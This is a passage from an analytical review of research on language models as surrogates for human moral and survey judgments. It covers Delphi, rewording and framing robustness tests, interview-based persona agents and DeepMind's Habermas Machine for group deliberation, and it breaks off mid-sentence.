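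In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed Delphi to predict judgments and not to prescribe a moral truth, and that they released the Norm Bank without endorsing what is in it. They also defend starting from the crowd. Researchers who program a machine with principles have to choose those principles, while a large collection of other people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They trace this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for the patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. (Rawls wanted considered judgments from competent judges, which is a lot to ask of a crowdworker labelling one-line situations.)

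Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent was described in the 2021 version of the paper as how often it predicted "the correct judgment", and in the 2025 version as how often its predictions matched "the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers". The change is a partial concession to the criticism, but Delphi's answers still don't mention whose opinion they predict. An answer of "It's wrong" sounds like advice rather than a forecast that anyone could check with a survey, such as "Most American crowdworkers would call this wrong".

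The confusion also affected how the team measured bias. They gave Delphi 8,094 statements that assign a human right to a group, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, most often for poor or homeless people and for people from places such as North Korea. When the statements read "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have accurately described countries where people lack those rights.

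Jiang and colleagues accept that a model trained on a crowd's judgments inherits the crowd's prejudices, and they cite Rawls's later view that moral theory has to work from principles as well as from judgments. They first tried adding training data on questions that Delphi had answered badly on its public website, which roughly halved the disagreements about rights, to 0.7 per cent. They also combined Delphi's verdicts with ten fixed moral principles and looked for the answer with the fewest contradictions, so that "genocide if it creates jobs" would come out as wrong. These seem sensible repairs for a system that people might consult, but a model adjusted towards principles that the crowd may not share no longer simply predicts the crowd's judgments. This weakens the defence that the model is only descriptive.

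### The 0.95 correlation

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues tested a model without Delphi's special training. They asked GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, to rate 464 scenarios from published psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Many readers took this as a sign that models could replace some human participants.

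In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 30 of the scenarios and four models, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The human figure for each scenario is an average over everyone who rated it, and averaging alone raises the correlation.

A set that mixes kind acts with cruel ones also makes a high correlation easy to achieve. People rated the 30 acts on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The 16 good acts averaged about 3.0 and the 14 bad acts about −2.7, with little variation within either group. Giving every good act one score and every bad act another would therefore produce a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages, matching the best model. The full set of 464 may contain more acts in between, which would make it a harder test.

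The scenarios may also have been in the models' training data, since they had appeared in published studies. Schröder and colleagues suspect that Dillion's scenarios use wording that is frequent in that data. If so, the correlation could partly reflect the overlap between the scenarios and the training text, and would be weak evidence of how well the model predicts judgments on new moral questions.

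The 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and later models easily reach the same correlation, so it no longer distinguishes good surrogates from poor ones. Researchers now make harder comparisons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites a study by Grizzard and colleagues in which the model's averages correlated almost perfectly with people's but differed from them on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. It also cites a benchmark of 15 models on seven large social surveys, in which the models' answers were too similar to one another and reproduced changes over time poorly.

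The three tests below measure more than whether a model matches the average human judgment. None includes a model released in 2026, so the error rates may not apply to the best current systems.

### Similar words with a different meaning

To test whether the models understood the scenarios or relied on familiar wording, Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of their 30 scenarios by altering only a few words. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". In another, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted ones. They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned them to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios. Each model rated both versions ten times.

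People noticed the difference, and their average went from −2.94 to 0.48 for the beard and from 2.60 to −1.35 for the prisoners. The figures for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, barely changed, going from −3.90 to −3.82 for the beard and from 3.86 to 3.81 for the prisoners.

| Predictor | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average size of change after rewording |
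|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People's ratings of the original scenarios | – | 0.54 | 0 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average. The last row of the table serves as a no-change baseline. Using people's ratings of the original sentences to predict their ratings of the reworded ones would give a correlation of 0.54. The two OpenAI models did slightly worse than this, and the other two only slightly better.

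Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments to simulate participants, but that training gave it no advantage here.

The test is limited because it has only thirty scenarios, and the researchers chose both the scenarios and the changes. Some of the new versions are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", though the researchers told both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake. The models gave a rating straight away, and a newer model that reasons before it answers might well distinguish "shame" from "shave". Still, the same models had looked almost perfect on the original sentences.

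### The same events told differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tried the reverse, changing the presentation while leaving the moral conflict alone. They took 2,939 dilemmas posted on "Am I the Asshole?" between January and March 2025, recent enough to make it less likely that the models had trained on them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or gave no verdict.

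Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of these versions and found that all preserved the central conflict. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the instructions.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong" | 10.8% |
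| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The instructions' position in the prompt | 22.5% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions at all, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from 100 unaltered dilemmas, which each of the four models judged.

Some of these changes are noise. When the researchers asked the same question three times, the answers were not unanimous in 8.3 per cent of cases on average. They conclude that trivial edits change answers no more often than repeating the question does. But they compared the single answer to each edited version with the majority of three answers to the original. A fourth answer to the original would differ from that majority less often than the three differ among themselves, so the trivial edits probably had a small effect of their own.

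The effect of point of view is clearly larger than the noise, but the rewriting changed more than the grammar. The first-person version removed the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?", and each format had its own evaluation prompt. The forum's language is useful information for a model that stands in for Reddit users, because people who post there are usually told that the other person was to blame.

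With no instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice. They gave no verdict in 21 per cent of cases and blamed the narrator in 9.2 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent under the standard prompt. A second model sorted these free-form replies into categories, and human annotators agreed only moderately on which category each reply belonged in. Anyone using such a model to stand in for people would need human answers to decide which prompt predicts better.

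Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, does not explain all of this. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the models became slightly more likely to blame them. In one dilemma, a man whose girlfriend became anxious from caffeine asked whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When a statement of his innocence replaced his closing question, three models blamed him.

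Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were not much more consistent. Four of them changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts across the different instructions. The researchers also looked for places where a model checked or reconsidered its first conclusion. Verdicts agreed across all the instructions in 37.9 per cent of the cases where the model did this every time, compared with 76.2 per cent of the cases where it never did. Hard cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so this difference isn't evidence that rechecking makes verdicts worse.

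van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the rewritten dilemmas to people. People's verdicts also vary with presentation, and the participants in the kidney studies often contradicted themselves on divisive cases even when nothing important had changed. A perfect surrogate should be unstable where people are. These results show that a model's verdict from a single prompt is unreliable, but not that models are more easily swayed than people.

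### The same verdict with different motives

A model could match people's judgments of who behaved well without matching their judgments of motive. Wu and Dreher tested this with an existing study of whistleblowing. In the study's story, a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or a newspaper. On a scale from 1 to 6, samples of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and four possible motives: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. Five models answered the same questions while simulating people, with 200 personas for each version of the story and each human sample.

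The models' average character ratings correlated strongly with those of the smaller human sample, at 0.90 to 0.95. Correlation is the usual measure of agreement, but here it was based on only four averages, one for each decision the physician could make. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the physician who went to the newspaper no higher than the one who kept quiet.

The table shows how much average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent.

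| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

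People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, mainly for being dutiful. They did not think the physician was more eager to help others, and they suspected more hostility. All five models rated the physician who reported as more eager to help, and three rated that physician as less hostile.

People who saw the physician as hostile tended to rate the physician's character lower. In four of the five models, this link was significantly weaker and close to zero. This comparison calls for some caution because the models often gave the highest possible rating, and ratings that vary little can hide a link. Wu and Dreher also point out that people and models rated motives and character together, so the data can't show that either judged the motive first and based the verdict on it.

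The personas had little effect on the ratings. Changing a simulated person's age by nearly 16 years, the gap between the average ages of the two human samples, moved the ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. Demographic details give little information about a person, and researchers who build a persona agent from a long interview give the model far more.

All this comes from one story about one physician, so the particular bias towards heroic motives may not appear elsewhere.

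### New cases, minority views and reasons

If a model accurately predicts people's average judgments on a random sample of scenarios from a large collection, it should do about as well on the rest. The rewording test and the rule-breaking cases show that its predictions can easily fail when new scenarios differ from the old ones in a morally relevant way.

Schröder and colleagues think the failure is inherent in how language models learn. In their view, a model trained on text will treat similar strings of words alike, whether or not they mean the same thing. This seems too strong, since they acknowledge that larger models make fewer of the classic mistakes, such as confusing opposites. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no practical method can use observations to build a model that responds as people would to every possible input. That rules out a perfect surrogate,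 though an imperfect one could still be useful.

The harder objection is a practical one they take from Harding and colleagues. Researchers can only find out whether a model works on a new kind of case by asking people about cases of that kind, which gives them much of the data they hoped to do without. A small sample of human answers can justify using the model on thousands of similar questions, but it doesn't help with a question for which no human answer is available yet.

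Averages also don't show how much people disagree. People's average rating for the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners was −1.35, with a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale only eight points wide, so many of them must have been far from that average. A model that answered −1.35 every time would match the average but miss the disagreement. Asking GPT-4o-mini the question ten times didn't recover the range of opinion either, as its answers had a standard deviation of 0.07.

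In principle a model could do better by predicting the share of people who hold each view. Delphi's training resembles this, since it rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever judgment the crowdworker wrote. Talat and colleagues accept that such a model might at best reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken at that time. They object to treating the most common answer as the right one. When people guess the weight of an ox, the average guess can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, and majorities have been badly wrong. Talat and colleagues cite slavery and hostility to Roma people, which is still the majority view in some parts of Europe.

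They argue that moral opinion changes through debate and dissent, which a model of current opinion leaves out. A poll taken when slavery was widely accepted could have counted the abolitionists correctly without indicating that they would win. To forecast that, a model would need to predict which arguments would persuade people who did not yet agree, so it would need their reasons as well as their verdicts. The whistleblowing results suggest how a model could go wrong here. If people learned that the physician had reported a rival out of spite, many would probably think less of the physician. A model whose verdict barely depends on hostility might not change its rating, even though its first rating had matched theirs.

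## Simulated individuals built from interviews

Park and colleagues had 1,052 Americans give interviews of about two hours and answer the same survey twice. The researchers built a persona agent from each interview transcript and compared the agent's answers with the person's own.

### From interview to prediction

An AI interviewer conducted the interviews by voice. It read questions from a script by the American Voices Project, an existing study of life in the United States, so the researchers could not choose questions that would help with their own tests. The script starts with the participant's life story and goes on to family, work, health, money, religion, politics and race. After each answer, GPT-4o either generated a follow-up question or moved on. The average participant got 82 follow-ups on top of the 99 scripted questions and spoke about 6,500 words.

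Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), took a 44-item personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To predict someone's answers, the researchers put the whole transcript into a prompt, added up to four questions, and told the model to answer "exactly as this person would". The first version of the study used GPT-4o and included notes on the participant in the prompt, which GPT-4o had written in the roles of a psychologist, a political scientist and other experts. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and drops the notes, which made no difference. Making the model reason for longer didn't help either.

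For comparison, the researchers built other agents from demographic details, a short self-description, the person's other survey answers, or those answers and the interview together. They also removed 27 of the 177 GSS questions because the interview had asked nearly the same thing. Keeping them would have raised the interview agents' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

(Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. The study's design and data collection came first.)

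### Normalised accuracy

Normalised accuracy is an agent's rate of agreement with a person's answers divided by the noise ceiling, which is the rate at which that person gives the same answers two weeks later. If an agent matches 68 per cent of someone's answers and that person repeats 80 per cent of them, the normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 85 per cent.

The study's best-known result is a figure of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief, reported that the agents replicated people's GSS answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did themselves. This is easy to misread as 85 per cent of answers correct. A revised abstract, still under the original title *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gives 83 per cent for interviews, 82 for surveys and 86 for both. The latest version confirms these figures for GPT-4o and adds higher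 ones for the newer model:

| What the agent was given | GPT-4o: raw | GPT-4o: normalised | Opus 5.5: raw | Opus 5.5: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 56.2% | 71% | 60.4% | 77% |
| Short self-description | 56.2% | 71% | 59.7% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 82% | 69.3% | 88% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 83% | 69.4% | 88% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |

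Agents given only a person's age, race, gender, party and ideology had a normalised accuracy of 77 per cent. Agents given an interview were no more accurate overall than agents given a set of survey answers. When the researchers deleted four fifths of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

Normalised accuracy can also be too high because the researchers calculated it for each person and then averaged the results. Suppose agents score 0.8 for each of two people, whose self-agreement is 1.0 and 0.6. The average score equals the average self-agreement, but the two ratios average 1.07. This probably explains why, oddly, the agents with both sources have a normalised score of 1.00 on the personality test although their raw correlation is 0.86 and the participants' own is 0.95. The latest version of the paper puts the raw figures first.

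Older methods are strong competitors when a question has been asked before. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, a standard statistical method, on other participants' answers to each target question. Given a person's demographic details and other survey answers, the trees were right 72.6 per cent of the time, about the same as the best persona agents. When trained on answers from only 200 other people, they were right 69.8 per cent of the time. The public GSS from 2022 was closer to the study's aggregate results than any agent was. On the questions the two surveys shared, an average of 7.1 per cent of the GSS answers would have to change to match those results, compared with 10.6 per cent for the best agents. The case for persona agents is therefore strongest for questions that nobody has answered yet.

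### The moral questions

Thirty of the 150 remaining GSS questions concern social and moral attitudes. For these, Park and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce given how common each answer is. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Predictor (Opus 5.5 agents) | Accuracy on social and moral questions | Kappa |
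|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 61% | 0.16 |
| Interview | 65% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 68% | 0.37 |
| Interview and survey answers | 69% | 0.40 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79% | 0.62 |

Dividing the best agents' accuracy by the participants' own gives 87 per cent, but doing the same with kappa gives 65 per cent. The first figure is higher because accuracy counts matches the agents would get by chance.

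One question in the GPT-4o results was whether a police officer may strike a citizen who has said vulgar things to the officer. The interview agents were right 94 per cent of the time, and their normalised accuracy was 100 per cent. Yet the correlation between their answers and people's was −0.01, so they did not identify the dissenters. Always giving the popular answer produces this pattern. The agents distinguished between people better on the death penalty for murder, with a correlation of 0.37, although their accuracy there was only 67 per cent.

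Interviews helped less with moral questions than with factual ones because people rarely volunteered the relevant opinion. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that interviewees had stated their answers to 1 per cent of the social and moral questions, and had stated or implied their answers to 24 per cent. They had stated or implied their answers to 70 per cent of the questions about facts and behaviour. The survey agents had an easier task because they were given the person's answers to similar questions. When predicting what someone thought of sex before marriage, for example, they were given that person's view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16.

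Where a transcript doesn't mention an issue, the model can guess from the person's politics. For example, Opus 5.5 inferred one participant's view on the death penalty from their statement that they were liberal "almost in all situations". Such guesses are often right, but they make the simulated people's attitudes follow their ideology too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.38 for agents with both sources, and 0.57 for agents with only demographic details. An interview can correct some of these guesses. One Republican's transcript mentions that he supported abortion rights, which his demographic details would not suggest.

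### Games and experiments

The economic games tested behaviour with real money. In the dictator game, for example, a participant divides five dollars with a stranger who has no say. The agents with both sources missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for agents with only demographic details and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The two-hour interviews therefore did almost nothing to help the model predict how generous someone would be.

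In one of the experiments, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, deliberately or by accident. People who read the deliberate version were more likely to choose a task about blame and punishment next. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations for people, 0.81 for agents with both sources and 2.52 for agents with demographic details. Across all five experiments, the agents with both sources typically exaggerated the effect about fivefold. They ranked the effects by size quite well (r = 0.92), but five experiments are too few to make that correlation very reliable.

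### Why other digital twins look so much worse

Correlations between digital twins and people averaged about 0.2 in the study by Peng and colleagues and never exceeded 0.26 in the one by Wang, Hunt and colleagues. These results seem hard to reconcile with the description of agents as "85 per cent as accurate" as people.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure, since Peng and colleagues' twins look about as good as Park and colleagues' best agents when scored on graded accuracy. Park and colleagues also report correlations across people, which allow a closer comparison:

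| Questions | Answers the interview states or implies | Interview agents' correlation with people | People's own correlation after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, graded answers | 41% (whole GSS) | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| GSS, yes or no | 41% (whole GSS) | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Personality traits | 53% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 6% | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The GSS correlations are estimates for the attitudes assumed to lie behind the answers, and such estimates tend to be higher than correlations between the answers themselves. Even so, the agents distinguished people much better on the GSS than the twins did in Peng and colleagues' studies.

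A lack of information about each person doesn't explain the difference. The twins came from a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people, and each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of those answers. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) thought the dataset promising for predicting individuals. The use of surveys instead of interviews doesn't explain the difference either, since Park and colleagues' survey agents did as well on the GSS as their interview agents. The language model is also an unlikely explanation. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1, but even the older GPT-4o gained 12 points on the GSS when Park and colleagues replaced demographic details with both interviews and surveys.

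Differences in the questions probably explain why Park and colleagues' agents matched people better than Peng and colleagues' twins did. The GSS and the interview both cover politics, religion, work and family, and the survey agents could see answers to neighbouring GSS questions. Peng and colleagues gave their twins 19 new studies, many of them on unfamiliar tasks. In the economic games, which were equally remote from the agents' source material, the correlation between Park and colleagues' agents and people fell to 0.11, below that of the twins. Giving both sets of questions to the same agents would be a cleaner test.

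The lower figures may be the better guide for a surrogate meant to answer new moral questions, because a persona agent can do well on issues close to ones the person has already discussed but fail on a dilemma the person has never considered.

### What a two-week retest can measure

As with the kidney choices, a retest doesn't show whether someone who answers differently made a mistake or changed their mind, and normalised accuracy treats both as unreliability.

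Suppose again that an agent matches 68 of a person's first 100 answers, and that the person would normally repeat 80. This time, the person thinks hard about ten of those 80 questions between the surveys and changes their mind on all ten. Self-agreement falls to 70, and the agent's normalised accuracy rises from 85 to 97 per cent, although its predictions are no better. Now suppose the ten original answers were among the agent's 68 matches. A second agent that predicted all ten revised answers, and otherwise made the same predictions as the first, would match only 58 of the first answers, for a normalised accuracy of 83 per cent. It would score lower than the first agent, which reproduced opinions the person had given up.

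Few participants are likely to have changed their minds in this way, so the data probably contain few considered revisions for a model to predict. Park and colleagues compared their retest with earlier GSS panels, which had questioned the same people three times at two-year intervals. Hout and Hastings had used those panels to estimate how reliable each answer was after allowing for real changes of opinion. If many people had changed their minds within two weeks, the retest correlations should have fallen below those estimates. Instead they averaged 0.81, against 0.73 in the panels, perhaps partly because people remembered their earlier answers. On sex, sexuality and abortion, the figures were 0.90 and 0.82.

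Scoring the agents on people's second answers would at least avoid marking them wrong when they correctly predict a changed answer. Park and colleagues did this as a check. Accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 per cent for agents given both interviews and survey answers, from 69.4 to 68.5 per cent for agents given interviews alone, and hardly at all for agents given demographic details. The agents that had seen survey answers from the first sitting lost the most, which suggests that some of their advantage came from how people happened to answer that day.

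The no-change baseline, which predicts that everyone will repeat their first answer, is right 79.5 per cent of the time, much more often than any of these agents. The baseline uses the first answers, which the researchers withheld from the agents, so the comparison is a poor measure of how well the agents model people. But it does mean that the study cannot establish that the agents can predict changes in people's answers. To test that, researchers would have to give the agents the first answers, give some participants a reason to reconsider theirs, and retest the others without one for comparison.

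## The Habermas Machine and other systems that predict agreement

Park and colleagues' agents predict how someone will answer a survey question. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, instead predicts which wording of a joint text the members of a group will endorse. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

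### From private opinions to a group statement

The system acts like a mediator who sees each party separately, so the members of a group never talk to each other. There are usually five of them. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, and most give reasons as well as a position. The rest of the procedure has six steps:

1. A language model receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidate group statements.
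2. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16.
3. The program holds an election with the predicted rankings, and the winner becomes a statement that the group will see.
4. The program repeats steps 1 to 3 to produce several statements. Members rate and rank these, and a real election picks one.
5. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system then writes revised statements that take the critiques into account, and members rank those too.
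6. Members choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. According to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer of the study, the group sees four statements at step 4, so these are the four that remain from 64 candidates.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The model that writes the statements has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters. It takes the question, one person's opinion (and critique, if there is one) and one candidate statement, and outputs a number. The researchers trained it on participants' rankings, using the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney studies, so a higher number means the person is more likely to prefer that statement to the others.

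The reward model is personalised only in that its input includes an opinion the person wrote. These opinions average 65 words, about a hundredth of the length of the interview used to build each of Park and colleagues' agents.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats all the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-identical statements don't split the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer all three versions of one statement to a rival, but each has a different favourite version, and the other two members prefer the rival. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes, but in pairwise comparisons every version beats it 3–2.

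### How much depends on each prediction

In a group of five, one wrong prediction can change the result. If members split 3 to 2 between two statements and the reward model wrongly predicts the preference of one member of the majority, the simulated election goes 3 to 2 the other way. The table shows how often the simulated election would pick the statement most members prefer if every prediction had the same chance of being right and the errors were independent.

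| True split | 70% of predictions right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 58% | 65% | 78% |
| 4–1 | 73% | 85% | 95% |
| 5–0 | 84% | 94% | 99% |

So a reward model that predicts each person's preference with 80% accuracy would still pick the less popular statement in a third of closely divided groups. In practice the damage may be smaller, because the best two of 16 candidates are often similar and members vote on the remaining statements afterwards. It could also be larger, because one model makes all five predictions. If it overrates long statements, for example, it will make the same mistake for every member.

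The main article gives no figure for how often the reward model is right, but the researchers compared it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, by having both predict the rankings from the same opinions. *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the study's supplementary material, reports that Gemini did better than chance but always significantly worse than the reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and had no training on the task, so the result is better evidence for the value of training on real rankings than for what a current model could do.

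The researchers also ran ablations, comparing the full system with versions that lacked the simulated election, the extra training of the statement writer, or both, to see what each part contributed. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

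This is good evidence that the predictions are useful, but weaker evidence that they are specific to each member, because a reward model that had only learned which statements nearly everyone likes would also improve the results. One could test this by swapping each member's opinion for a stranger's and measuring how much less accurate the predicted rankings become.

Even if the accuracy of these models were measured, it would not show how good the final statements are. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that use such models to fit a language model's output to one user. It found that the measures researchers usually optimise did not predict how well the systems performed in use. With larger language models, putting examples of the user's preferences straight into the prompt worked better.

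Other researchers have tried to give reward models better information about the individual. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features learned from everyone, much like the models of driverless-car votes, so a few answers can adapt the model to someone new. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model leads each user through a dialogue in which they criticise examples of an AI agent's behaviour and work out what they want from it. A second model then uses the dialogue to judge new examples on the user's behalf. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model can predict people better when they have first had help forming a view.

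### Which statements people preferred

The project involved 5,734 people, but each of its results comes from a subset of them. The comparison with human mediators used 439 participants in 75 groups. In each group, the researchers picked one person at random to be the mediator, trained them to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The other members then saw one statement from each source, without a critique phase. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

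The machine's advantage was modest, and the human mediators it was compared with were not professionals. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected how people ranked them, though participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings showed no detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

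The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants altogether, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time. They might have done so only because they had just put effort into criticising the initial one. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements written with and without those critiques. People ranked the statements written with critiques higher, so the critiques must have given the system information that it could not get from the opinions.

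Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. They converted every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured where it fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, 29 per cent of a group's members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine does not simply side with the majority. The measure is rough because an opinion's place on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the position its writer had reported.

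### Endorsement and change of mind

The reward model predicts how people will rank statements they are about to read. The system does not predict their views on the question itself afterwards; the study only measured those views. Participants rated their agreement with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after each session, which lasted about an hour and covered three questions.

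The researchers summarised the ratings as group agreement, the gap between the share of members who agree with the position and the share who disagree. If nobody is neutral, a 3–2 split scores 20 points, a 4–1 split 60 and a unanimous group 100.

| What participants did | Average change in group agreement |
|---|---|
| Used the machine, first set of groups | +8.6 points |
| Used the machine, second set | +9.3 points |
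| Used the machine, third set | +5.9 points |
| Read and rated each other's opinions | −0.5 points (not significant) |

Each person who moves from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so an average gain of 8 points equals a net move of one person in every five groups, or one participant in 25. The total number of people who changed position was higher. Among rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in about 30 per cent and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

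Participants reported that their views stayed the same in 60.3 per cent of rounds and moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent. A baseline that always predicts no change would have been right about the first set of rounds and wrong about the second. The Habermas Machine does not forecast changes in view, so it cannot be compared with this baseline. Its predictions of endorsement might still help to forecast who will move, because the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the other members' starting positions.

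The comparison in the last row of the table shows that reading other people's opinions was not enough to bring groups together. Those 372 participants could not reply to one another, had no critique phase and never saw a common text, so the comparison does not measure how the machine would do against an ordinary discussion. It is also unclear whether the machine itself caused groups to converge, because an exploratory analysis found a similar degree of convergence after rounds in which the human mediator had written the preferred statement.

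Participants gave all their second ratings at the end of the same session, so the study does not show whether the changes lasted. Some may have reported a position closer to the group's because they had just approved a statement that took that position.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from a website for paid online tasks. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits citizens' assemblies by lot. In April and May 2023, 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status met online for three weekly sessions of an hour. All groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions there was some evidence that they did:

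| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and marginal for the others. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, which could be due to chance, and opinion on Brexit did not change.

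A forecast of no change would have missed the five shares in the table by 11 points on average. The average error over all nine questions would be lower, because the table includes only the questions on which opinions shifted. It would be useful to know whether any model could have beaten that forecast, and on which questions, but the researchers did not try to predict the results.

The assembly was a weaker source of data on deliberation outcomes than a deliberative poll because it had no briefing material, no experts, and no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without taking part. A bias in the language model could also have moved every group in the same direction. To check for this, the researchers tested whether groups whose statements leaned towards a position moved further towards it. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).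 This is only mildly reassuring, since the test relies on the same rough measure of what a text supports.

### The forerunner and the problem of adding up

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe an earlier version of the system, which many of the same researchers built. It also generated 16 candidates and used a reward model to predict each member's reaction from their written opinion. But instead of holding an election, it combined the predicted levels of agreement, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, into one score with a social welfare function:

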